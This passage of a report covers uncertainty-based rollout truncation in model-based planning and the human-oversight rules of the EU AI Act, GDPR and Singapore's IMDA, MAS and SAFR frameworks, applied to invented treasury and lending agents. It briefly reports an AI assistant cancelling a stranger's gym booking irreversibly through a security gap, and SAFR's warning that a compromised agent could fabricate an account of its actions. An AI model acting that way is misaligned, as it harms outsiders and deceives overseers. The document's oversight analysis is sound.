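MBPO's schedule assumes that the model becomes reliable everywhere at about the same time. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its method, MACURA, trains an ensemble, a group of models fitted to different samples of the same data. The models' predictions tend to agree where data is plentiful and spread apart where it is sparse, and MACURA ends the rollout once the disagreement passes a threshold. It measures how far the models' whole predicted distributions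 differ, so it can separate uncertainty caused by too little data from ordinary randomness. If every model predicts that a customer is equally likely to pay today or tomorrow, the outcome is uncertain but the models agree.

A rollout can also drift badly even when no single step is very uncertain. Infoprop, the method in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025), therefore stops a rollout when the uncertainty is too high either in one step or in total along the path. It also filters out some of the randomness that comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which allowed much longer rollouts. Infoprop assumes that the model has no consistent bias in the regions where it is used, which is a strong assumption for a treasury. If no bank changed its terms in the two years of data, all the models in the ensemble will agree on the old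 terms, even if a bank has since changed them.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) combines a stopping rule with a maximum length. The rule's threshold comes from the uncertainty at a chosen depth near the end of a warm-up period, so engineers can set it for each dataset. The rule never stops a rollout before step 4, so the model always trains on at least four steps. A treasury planner shouldn't copy that minimum, because it would force the agent to keep predicting even when the models already disagree at step 2.

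### Very long rollouts

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, found a setting in which short rollouts, the usual advice, failed badly. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. Most methods protect it by penalising unfamiliar actions and keeping rollouts short. The researchers' method, NEUBAY, does neither. It uses 100 models and has no separate depth cap, so a rollout continues until the models' disagreement exceeds a threshold or the episode ends.

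The threshold was based on the disagreement on the recorded data. The most permissive setting allowed disagreement up to the highest value in that data, and rollouts often ran for 64 to 512 steps. On 12 simulated walking and running datasets, the average score was 80.1 with this setting. It fell to 45.1 with the threshold at the 99th percentile and to 22.5 at the 90th.

The short rollouts failed because the agent adds an estimate of all rewards after the last step, and that estimate tends to be too high for unfamiliar actions. With a discount of 0.99, the estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 13% after 200. A longer rollout replaces most of this estimate with predicted rewards, which were less biased in these tests. The long rollouts also depended on layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values. Without it, predictions on one task began to diverge after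 about 10 steps.

NEUBAY's results are good evidence that a low cap can cause errors, but they don't justify 200-step plans in a treasury. NEUBAY did best on poor data or data with fairly broad coverage. On data with narrow coverage, it was among the best methods in only 3 of 15 tasks. A company ledger is likely to have narrow coverage, because competent staff avoid the transfers that would show what goes wrong. The researchers also tuned their settings on results in the true environment, as is common on these benchmarks, but a treasury can't test settings with irreversible transfers. They suggest restoring the penalties for uncertain predictions where safety is critical.

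When a rollout stops early in training, the method can keep the reliable steps and discard the rest, but when the agent is about to act, stopping early can hide a problem. For example, a treasury forecast that stops at hour 3 can't show a shortfall at hour 8, and a poorly designed planner might score the plan as free of problems. The agent should reject a plan whose forecast stops early or send it to a person.

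### Checking the uncertainty estimates

A stopping rule based on the model's uncertainty is useful only if uncertainty is high when error is high. For NEUBAY, the rank correlation between the two was 0.80 on one dataset, so more uncertain forecasts usually had larger errors. But the correlation would be the same if every uncertainty estimate were ten times too small, so it can't be used to tell how large an error to expect, in dollars or any other unit, at a given level of uncertainty.

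Calibration is the stricter test. If the model gives a 95% range for the balance, the real balance should fall within that range in about 95% of replays. Engineers need to check this at each depth, because a model can be well calibrated at 1 hour and overconfident at 8. They should also check payroll nights and the plans the agent chose in the closed-loop tests separately, because good calibration over all the data can hide overconfidence in the plans that a search is most likely to choose.

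The most important measure of a stopping rule is how many large errors it misses. Suppose that, in 1,000 replays of the 8-hour forecast, 40 have errors above $200,000. The rule stops 30 of these early, along with 100 forecasts that would have been fine. It misses the other 10, which is 1% of forecasts, or about 88 a year at one plan an hour. The rule is worth having, but it can't replace the cap.

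Close agreement between the models might justify a higher cap for some forecasts. The 12-hour forecasts on which they agree closely might have a 95th-percentile error below $200,000, even though the figure for all 12-hour forecasts is $400,000. The company could then allow 12 hours in those cases and 8 in the rest. The engineers would have to confirm the lower error on replays they hadn't used to choose the agreement threshold, since a threshold nearly always looks better on the data used to choose it.

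### An agent that chooses its own depth

Language agents can also vary their depth. In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose at every step how far to look ahead, from 0 to a maximum called K_max. At 0, the agent acts without imagining anything. Otherwise, it proposes an action and a separate language model predicts the resulting text observation, and they repeat this until they reach the chosen depth. The agent then considers the imagined future and picks its real action.

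K_max was 5 on ALFWorld (a text simulation of household tasks), 8 on a set of science experiments, 7 on a shopping site and 3 on a test of software tools. The researchers based these limits on how many steps the tasks usually take, not on the prediction model's error. K_max is therefore not the kind of safety cap described in the procedure above, although engineers could use it to enforce one.

One version of the agent chooses its depth by following a prompt. The other learns to choose, and its training has three stages:

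1. For each step in an expert's demonstration, the researchers generate imagined futures of every permitted depth. They label the step with the depth that makes the agent most likely to choose the expert's action, after subtracting a charge for each imagined step.
2. The agent learns to copy both the expert's actions and these depth labels.
3. The agent practises on the tasks with reinforcement learning. Its reward is the task reward, minus a charge for every imagined step and a smaller charge for every real one.

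With Qwen3-8B as the agent's language model, the trained version completed 88.6% of 140 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 82.1% for the strongest trained alternative. Without the third stage, it completed 71.4%. The prompted version completed 41.4%, compared with 28.6% for an earlier method that searches a tree of imagined futures. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gains, because the trained agent reached only 78.1% when it used a similar amount of computation to generate several candidate actions and select one, without imagined futures.

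They also measured how accurate the imagined futures were by comparing the individual facts in each predicted state with those in the real one. Accuracy fell as depth increased. With a fixed depth, success on ALFWorld rose until 3 steps and then declined, presumably because the extra foresight no longer made up for the false facts. Adaptive depth achieved higher success than fixed depth and used less computation. It also beat a version that picked its depth at random, which shows that choosing the right moments to look further ahead helped more than varying the depth alone.

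The agent learned to balance success against the use of computation, which is different from avoiding harm. Its reward subtracts 0.2 for each imagined step and 0.01 for each real step, so looking one step ahead is penalized 20 times as heavily as acting. Those penalties may suit a benchmark that can restart after every mistake. In a treasury, real steps should have the larger penalty, because imagining an extra hour uses almost no resources and a real transfer can't be recalled. The reward also subtracts 0.1 for an invalid action, but it doesn't distinguish a harmful action from a wasted one.

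An average success rate can hide the same problem. An agent could learn that most transfers are routine, choose a depth of 0 for them, and do well for months before one of them empties the payroll account. A company that uses adaptive depth should therefore set a minimum as well as a maximum. For a transfer into the deposit account, the minimum should be the consequence horizon. If that exceeds the maximum, the agent shouldn't make the transfer based on its own forecast. Liu and colleagues tested their method only in text simulations, and they warn that hallucinated rollouts could lead to unsafe actions with real tools or robots.

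### When there is no depth to set

Language agents that plan within their own reasoning have no K to limit, but in practice their lookahead is still limited. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) shows how much reward an agent can lose if it looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps and ignores all later rewards. When the decisive rewards lie just beyond those k steps, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to H/(k + 1). For a 24-step task, that ratio is 8 with two steps of lookahead, 4 with five and 2 with eleven.

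Engineers can estimate this lookahead by building test cases in which an attractive transfer causes a missed payment 2, 4, 8 or 12 steps later, and seeing at what distance the agent stops avoiding the transfer. The result won't be a reliable limit, since the same agent may look further ahead on one run than on another. But it can still show that an agent regularly misses harms well within the consequence horizon.

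What a company can enforce are limits on the agent's plans and actions:

| Limit | What it restricts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a written plan | How much the agent proposes at once | A single step can be "settle all open invoices" |
| Real actions | How many times the agent acts in a run | One transfer can empty the payroll account |
| Money | How much the agent can move | A small shortfall can still stop a payroll run |
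| Time | How long the agent works | The effects of its last transfer appear after it stops |
| Permissions | Which accounts and tools the agent can use | It can do harm with the accounts it is allowed to use |

A limit on written steps is probably the weakest of the five, although it looks the most like a depth cap. The agent can describe a large action as one step, and a short written plan doesn't show that the agent considered what happens next. Limits on money and permissions are much stronger because the bank or the company's software can enforce them regardless of the agent's reasoning. The money limit has to cover the total over the consequence horizon, or the agent can get around it with many small transfers.

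Limits on money and permissions restrict the damage an agent can do when it fails to foresee a missed payment, but they don't help it foresee one. A depth cap stops the agent from relying on poor long-range forecasts but doesn't limit the size of a transfer. A company whose agent has a depth setting therefore needs both. If the agent has no such setting, the limits on money and permissions must be tight enough that the company could survive a transfer made without a useful forecast.

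## What law and official guidance require of human review

Companies set the caps and limits described so far for themselves, but the law also requires human oversight for some uses of AI. That oversight can mean approving an action in advance, being able to step in while the agent works, or reviewing its actions afterwards. Only approval in advance can prevent an irreversible transfer, and the law requires it less often than the phrase "human oversight" suggests.

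### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are products that need safety checks under EU law, such as medical devices, or AI used as a safety component in them (Annex I). Others are used for sensitive purposes (Annex III), which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

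The treasury agent almost certainly falls outside both groups, because it only moves a company's money between that company's accounts. A missed payroll would hurt employees, but the classification depends mainly on the system's intended purpose, not on every harm it could cause.

Suppose a bank builds an agent to decide on personal loans (the bank and its figures are invented). The transition model predicts an applicant's income, spending and debts month by month under each loan the bank might offer. The agent chooses the offer, or the refusal, with the best predicted result over the next 12 months, but the loans run for three years. A student who will start a well-paid job in month 14 would seem unable to repay, because the forecast ends before the job starts.

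The bank can't escape the high-risk rules by having an employee sign each decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address this. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, human involvement doesn't affect classification because it doesn't change what the system is for. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applications, which stays high-risk even if a manager approves the final hire. The draft isn't binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, in *Draft High Risk Guidelines*, gave the end of 2026 as the planned date for a final version.

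The duties haven't started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already in service by the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

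### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 sets out how providers, who develop a system, must make human oversight possible, and Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, who use it. The bank is both provider and deployer because the Act's definitions treat a provider's own use of a system as putting it into service, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

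The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 14 expressly requires approval before action in only one case. When a remote biometric identification system matches someone, for example by picking out a face in camera footage, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

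No equivalent rule covers loans or hiring, so the lending agent could refuse applicants without prior human approval and still comply. However, oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context. For an irreversible action that would do serious harm, prior approval may be the only measure that meets this standard.

Most of Article 14 is about what overseers can do while the system is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to:

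- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

An overseer cannot do several of these things without knowing where the forecast ends. A loan officer who reads that the student will run out of money in month 9 can interpret the prediction correctly only if she knows that the agent's forecast did not extend to month 14. If she doesn't know this, she has no particular reason to override the refusal.

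Stopping in a safe state is also harder for an agent that carries out several steps of a plan at a time. Suppose the lending agent replaces a customer's credit card with a cheaper loan by cancelling the card and then issuing the loan. If someone presses the stop button between the two steps, the customer has neither. The designer therefore has to decide what stopping means for each sequence, and could, for example, have the agent issue the loan first. An agent with an execution length of one reconsiders after every action, but a stop can still leave the job half done.

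Article 26, also on the European Commission's site, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clerk who may not reject a recommendation wouldn't qualify, nor would a senior manager who has never learned how the forecasts work. Neither article sets a minimum share of bad decisions that overseers must catch.

After the action, deployers must monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents, which include serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission has issued draft guidance and a reporting template for these incidents. Financial institutions meet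 the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law.

Deployers must keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for the lending agent, because the bank can't check a 12-month forecast that it deleted halfway through. The bank would need to keep each forecast for at least a year, and preferably for the three years of the loan so that it can learn what the agent missed after month 12. The logs should also include the predicted states, because the bank couldn't tell from loans and refusals alone whether a bad decision came from a wrong forecast or from one that didn't look far enough ahead.

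Under the Omnibus, the Commission is to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, among others, so more detailed guidance should follow. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has its own guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*, based on the 2024 text of the Act.

### When following a score counts as an automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the lending agent. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the regulation's examples.

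An organisation may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU's SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21) made it much harder to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general account of its method but no details of the calculation, and it argued that the lenders made the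 decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the automated decision, the applicant would have to question a lender that couldn't explain the score, and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

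The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Suppose the bank's loan officers review 1,000 refusals that the agent recommends and reverse four. The agent may be right nearly every time, but the bank would struggle to argue that its officers make the decisions unless it can show what they examined and that they could have decided otherwise.

The SCHUFA ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so applying it to a bank's own agent is an extension, though a natural one. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 support this extension. Under them, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement.

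Article 22 therefore lets the bank choose when a person looks at the case. A loan officer can genuinely decide before the refusal goes out, so the decision is not solely automated. Or the agent can decide under one of the exceptions, and a person reconsiders if the applicant objects. The article has no rule about stopping a system while it runs.

Later review can work well for the student, because the bank can still grant the loan. It would be of little use after a transfer has left payroll short. Article 22 doesn't cover the treasury agent anyway, because moving money between company accounts isn't a decision about an individual. The Commission's proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus entered into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

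### Singapore's checkpoints for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is advice for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It concentrates on agents built on generative AI, so the treasury agent, which searches through a ledger model's forecasts, is outside its focus. The advice still suits that agent, as it would a version that fell within the focus because a language model proposed the transfers.

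IMDA recommends that organisations define checkpoints where an agent needs human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also describes four levels of human involvement. The last column applies them to the treasury agent, with invented figures:

| Level | What the person does | Treasury agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action | The treasurer approves every transfer |
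| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | The treasurer approves every payment and can take over the day's transfers |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or deals with failures | The treasurer approves transfers above €100,000 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit afterwards | The treasurer checks the month's transfers |

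For most agents, the top two levels differ greatly. A research agent might read hundreds of pages before it takes a significant step. But IMDA lists making a payment as an example of a significant step, and the treasury agent only makes payments, so the treasurer would approve every transfer at either level.

"Irreversible" also needs interpreting. Nobody can recall any of the agent's transfers, but a transfer from the operating account to payroll is easy to offset an hour later with a transfer back. Money moved to the deposit account is unavailable for 24 hours. A sensible checkpoint would treat only transfers to the deposit account as irreversible, since only they can cause a missed payment before anyone can correct them.

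These checkpoints might not have protected Wednesday's payroll. The €400,000 transfer exceeds the invented threshold, so the treasurer would have reviewed it, but with the same six-hour forecast. IMDA lists faulty plans among the risks, including plans that contradict the user's intent or drift from an earlier plan. The treasury agent's plan did neither; it followed its score exactly but ended too early.

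IMDA recommends auditing both the agent and the human oversight afterwards. The current version of its guidance added practices against automation bias, such as monitoring how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond. If the treasurer approved every plan within ten seconds for six months, the company would have good reason to test whether she notices bad ones. IMDA also acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale.

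Financial institutions in Singapore have a second set of guidelines, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The requirements for oversight and risk-management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those for life-cycle controls and capability follow a year later, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Monetary Authority of Singapore published AI risk management operationalisation handbook*. The guidelines would therefore cover a treasury agent at a Singaporean bank but not the same agent at a manufacturer.

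Ignoring MAS guidelines isn't an offence, but it can count against an institution when MAS assesses its risks. According to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), MAS asked in its November 2025 draft for controls proportionate to the risk throughout a system's life, including human oversight and testing. Fintech News Singapore reports that the MAS chairman called the approach "principles-based", which probably leaves each institution to decide where an agent needs prior approval, where a person must be able to intervene and where a later check is enough. A separate industry white paper, SAFR, covers when a person should be involved in an agent's action.

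### Whether any rule sets a rollout depth

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, and Article 22 of the GDPR don't set a rollout depth or specify who must approve one. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI", but in a list of codes that describe which technologies a certification body is qualified to assess.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what it is able to do) from its autonomy (how freely it decides). Rollout depth is neither, because the treasury agent could make the same transfers, with the same approvals, whether its depth cap was 6 or 20.

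A technical standard or industry-specific rule could still limit rollout depth, so a company should check those that apply to it before assuming it can choose any depth. More standards may also come, since the ones meant to support the high-risk rules are late, according to the Omnibus's recitals.

Several general duties in the AI Act reach the choice of depth without mentioning it. For the lending agent, they would work roughly as follows:

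| Duty | What it means for a 12-month cap |
|---|---|
| Identify and reduce foreseeable risks (Article 9) | The provider considers what happens in months 13 to 36, including to applicants whose income rises late |
| Document key design choices and the reasons for them (Article 11 and Annex IV) | The provider records why it chose 12 months for a three-year loan |
| State limitations and accuracy in the instructions (Article 13) | The instructions explain where the forecast ends and how much worse it is at month 12 than at month 1 |
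| Achieve appropriate accuracy (Article 15) | The provider tests the forecasts at the depth the agent uses |
| Enable and assign competent overseers (Articles 14 and 26) | Loan officers know which months the forecast leaves out |
| Follow the instructions for use (Article 26) | A deployer doesn't raise the cap above the documented limit |

This reading is an inference from broadly worded duties, and no court has tested it. But it fits the ordinary meaning of the words, because a forecast's length is one of its limitations.

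The duties also make it risky to change the cap on rollout depth casually. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If the provider tested and documented depths from 6 to 12 months, it foresaw a move from 12 to 9. A move to 24 months, where nobody has measured the model's accuracy, could be a substantial modification.

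A deployer that makes such a change to a system it bought becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes on all of a provider's duties. A recital of the Act gives "significant change" essentially the same meaning, so raising the cap could also end the exemption for a system that was in service before the rules began.

The current version of IMDA's framework recommends change-management processes to keep small changes from having outsized effects. This is relevant to changing a rollout depth cap, which is often a single number in a configuration file. The framework also distinguishes structural and rule-based controls, such as a depth cap in code, from instructions in a prompt.

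The AI Act makes the provider responsible for these choices, but a provider is usually a company, and the duties in the table don't specify who inside it must approve the rollout depth. At the lending bank, the approver could be an engineer, a credit manager or a committee. If the treasury agent's owners are outside the financial sector, none of these rules would require them to justify a cap of 6 to anyone.

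## Deciding which plans a person must review

No law specifies which of a treasury agent's plans a person must review at an ordinary company, so the company has to write its own rules. It needs review triggers, which are conditions set in advance that send a plan to a person before the agent carries out any of it. Without them, someone has to decide whether each plan is worth checking, and an agent that plans every hour makes 8,760 plans a year.

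Take the invented company that keeps its accounts in dollars. Its agent can look 8 hours ahead, withdrawals from its deposit account take 12 hours, and it holds a cash buffer of $200,000. It could use these seven triggers, with invented thresholds:

| Trigger | What it concerns | Definition for the treasury |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible effects | Consequences | A transfer that staff can't undo within an hour |
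| Size of possible loss | Consequences | Transfers that total more than $250,000 in 12 hours |
| Effects on outsiders | Consequences | A change to when a supplier or customer receives money |
| Unfamiliar state | Reliability | Balances, dates or accounts unlike those in the training data |
| Disagreement among models | Reliability | At least one model predicts a balance below the buffer |
| Consequences beyond the depth cap | Reliability | Effects that can appear after hour 8 |
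| Request to exceed the cap | Reliability | The agent or an employee asks for a rollout longer than 8 hours |

### Triggers about consequences

Irreversible effects justify review in advance because a later review can't undo the damage, but it is hard to know which actions have such effects. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the gym's booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It cancelled the place of the person ahead of him, which moved him from fourth to third, and it couldn't restore the booking. A list of irreversible actions would not have included cancelling a stranger's reservation, because nobody knew the agent could do it. It is safer to list the actions that staff know how to undo and treat everything else as irreversible.

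The relevant loss is what the company would lose if the forecast were wrong. The predicted loss is useless as a trigger for review, since a planner rarely proposes a plan that its own model predicts will go badly. The amount transferred is a rough estimate of the relevant loss, but the company can calculate it without the model.

Effects on outsiders need their own trigger for review because they may cost the company nothing. The gym member who asked for help lost no money and gained a place. Suppose the treasury agent could also choose when to pay suppliers. Delaying a $60,000 payment by a week might leave a small supplier unable to pay its staff, but the agent's score would include only the $35 or so that the company earned in interest at 3%.

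### Triggers about reliability

A model has little basis for its predictions in a state unlike any in its training data. Engineers can measure how far each state lies from its nearest neighbours in that data and set a review threshold that 1% of ordinary hours exceed, which would flag about 88 plans a year. They should measure combinations of values, because $3 million in the operating account might be normal at the end of a quarter but very unusual on a Sunday in May. They should also check the predicted states, since a plan can start from an ordinary state and lead to balances the company has never held.

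Disagreement among several models can reveal an unreliable forecast even when the current state looks normal. Suppose four models predict a payroll balance of $450,000 in 8 hours and a fifth predicts $150,000. The average is $390,000, well above the buffer, but the fifth forecast may reflect a real risk. A cautious rule is to send the plan to a person when any model predicts a breach, but this produces more false alarms as the company adds models.

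Both signals can miss a change in the bank's terms, which leaves the balances looking the same as before.

The review trigger for consequences beyond the depth cap applies to every transfer into the deposit account because the forecast leaves out hours 9 to 12. It should also apply when a stopping rule ends a rollout early.

A request to exceed the cap suggests that the important result occurs beyond the depth the engineers tested. The reviewer might allow a 12-hour rollout as extra information, but she should know that the measured error at 12 hours is twice the buffer. Her approval should cover only that plan. If the requests continue, the cap probably needs to be reconsidered, and a treasurer working through a queue of transfers is not in a good position to reset it.

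### Why the company needs both kinds

Suppose the company has just moved an account to a new bank that charges $40 per transfer, a fee that does not appear in the model's training data. The agent shuffles $20,000 back and forth every hour to earn a few cents of interest. Each transfer is small, easy to reverse and internal, so none of the consequence triggers applies. The fees come to $960 a day, or $28,800 over 30 days. The unfamiliar account would have triggered a review of the first transfer.

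Suppose the company has raised its buffer to $400,000 and its cap to 12 hours, and the deposit bank then lengthens its notice period to 24 hours. The agent proposes to deposit $900,000. The state is familiar, the models' predictions agree, and the rollout covers the 12 hours that used to matter, so none of the four reliability triggers fires. The plan goes to the treasurer only because the transfer is large and irreversible. The treasurer may have read the bank's letter about the new notice period.

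Nakrani's self-published scheme for human review also separates a model's confidence from the harm an action could do. A model can be confident about a harmful action or unsure about a harmless one, such as a draft summary for internal use. The scheme therefore sorts actions into four tiers by potential harm, uncertainty, reversibility, policy sensitivity and novelty.

Sending every triggered plan to a person is simple but could require many reviews. If each of the seven triggers applied to 1% of plans, independently of the others, 6.8% of plans would need review, or about 595 a year. Some of those plans could be handled with a less demanding safeguard. For example, when an unfamiliar state is the only trigger, the agent could make one small reversible transfer and wait for the result.

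The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. Holding a transfer at 03:00 is usually safe, but not if it was meant to top up the payroll account before a 05:00 run. Each trigger therefore needs a deadline and a default action, and sometimes a second person to call.

### SAFR: a checkpoint before every action

*Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) describes how a financial institution could build such triggers into its software. Singapore's central bank, MAS, published this industry white paper on 3 July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, MAS developed it with Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

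SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. The agent's proposal arrives in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that process it:

1. Agent identity matches the proposal to a registered agent before any other check begins.
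2. The controls repository holds the institution's rules, drawn from its own policies, regulation, product terms and the user's instructions.
3. The disposition engine compares the action with the relevant rules and chooses one of four outcomes.
4. The audit log records the decision in a form that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

These are the four outcomes, with invented treasury examples:

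| Outcome | What happens to the action | Treasury example |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | It doesn't go ahead | A transfer to an unknown account |
| Escalate | It waits for a person's approval | $400,000 to the deposit account |
| Auto-execute | It goes ahead | $30,000 from operating to payroll |
| Observe | It goes ahead, with a flag for later review | The same $30,000 on the first day with a new bank |

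"Observe" is the outcome most likely to give false reassurance. It suits a transfer that staff can undo, but if the money goes into the deposit account, the treasurer sees the flag after the company has lost access to the money.

The disposition engine chooses between outcomes using five factors, which *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists as reversibility, financial materiality, severity of customer impact, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. Treblle sells software that monitors the traffic between programs, so it gains if banks adopt SAFR. The first four factors concern consequences, and novelty overlaps with the unfamiliar-state trigger. Some of SAFR's other controls test the quality of the agent's evidence. None of the five factors covers how far ahead the agent looked, so a company with a planning agent would have to add its own rule for that to the repository.

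Neither PYMNTS nor Rajah & Tann Asia identifies who receives an escalated action, beyond describing a human approver. The white paper criticises current practice, in which escalation is "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag" (quoted by Boksic), with no deadline or audit record. An institution that adopts SAFR should name the approver for each type of action and a substitute for nights and holidays.

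For every decision, the log records the envelope as the agent submitted it, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and how long each stage took. A planning agent's envelope should also contain the predicted balances, the rollout depth and the model version.

Fintech News Singapore reports two ways to install the checkpoint. An institution can have the agent produce the record before each action, or it can put a gateway in front of its systems to intercept the agent's requests. A gateway works with existing agents, but a transfer request normally contains an amount and two account numbers, not a rollout. The gateway could therefore apply triggers based on consequences, but not those based on disagreement or rollout depth.

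The agent's record can include the rollout, but the record may be false. According to Boksic, the white paper itself warns that a sophisticated attack could make an agent fabricate a consistent account of its actions. Ordinary code in the planner should write the depth and the disagreement into the record, and the gateway should check the amounts independently.

SAFR reviews actions one at a time, while the treasurer needs to judge a plan as a whole. A step that looks harmless alone can start a harmful sequence, so the controls need access to the rest of the plan and to running totals.

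SAFR is an industry proposal. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and it doesn't anticipate future guidance. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because earlier MAS frameworks began as voluntary guidance and later shaped its supervision. This is a legal commentator's forecast, though a reasonable one.

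There is also little public evidence yet of how well SAFR works. Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026) reprints the MAS announcement, which mentions SAFR's use in payments and treasury operations and credits it with greater efficiency. The announcement does not include counts of the bad actions that the checkpoints stopped or the good ones they delayed.

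### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself, on average, when

chance the plan is bad × loss if it is bad × chance the reviewer catches it > cost of the review.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 0.5% of the plans that set off a certain trigger are bad, and a bad plan costs the company $150,000 in penalties and emergency borrowing. The expected loss is $750 per plan. Suppose a review costs $150: $90 for 45 minutes of the treasurer's time, about $20 of interest lost while a $2 million transfer waits three hours, and about $40 because she wrongly rejects 4% of good plans at a cost of $1,000 each.

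The review saves $112.50 if the treasurer catches 15% of bad plans and $375 if she catches 50%. It breaks even at 20%, so only the higher rate justifies the review. The company can't learn her catch rate from the number of plans she approves. It has to test her on plans it already knows are bad.

Triggers help because they raise the share of bad plans among those the reviewer reads. If only 0.05% of the agent's plans are bad, reviewing all of them at a 50% catch rate saves an average of $37.50 per plan, a quarter of what each review costs. A trigger that selects plans ten times as likely to be bad makes the same review worthwhile.

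The company should judge each trigger by the plans that only it catches. Suppose disagreement among models flags 300 plans a year, and other triggers already send 250 of them to the treasurer. Removing the disagreement trigger would save 50 reviews, which cost $7,500, so the company should keep it only if those 50 plans contain enough bad ones to justify that cost.

A review that passes the test can still be a poor choice. If the agent makes one deposit transfer a day, reviewing them all costs $54,750 a year. The larger cash reserve would let the company raise its cap to 12 hours for about $6,000 a year, the cost of 40 reviews, and it doesn't depend on the treasurer paying attention.

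### Where the calculation breaks down

An average is a poor guide to losses that the company couldn't survive. Suppose every plan carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $50 million loss, which would bankrupt the company. The expected loss is $500 per plan, so at a 20% catch rate, a review saves $100 on average and fails the test. Yet over ten years and 87,600 plans, the chance of at least one such loss is 58%.

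Checking every plan would cost $1.3 million a year and lower the ten-year risk only to 50%, because the treasurer would still miss four out of five bad plans. The company should instead make a loss of that size impossible, for example by having the bank refuse any transfer above a fixed limit.

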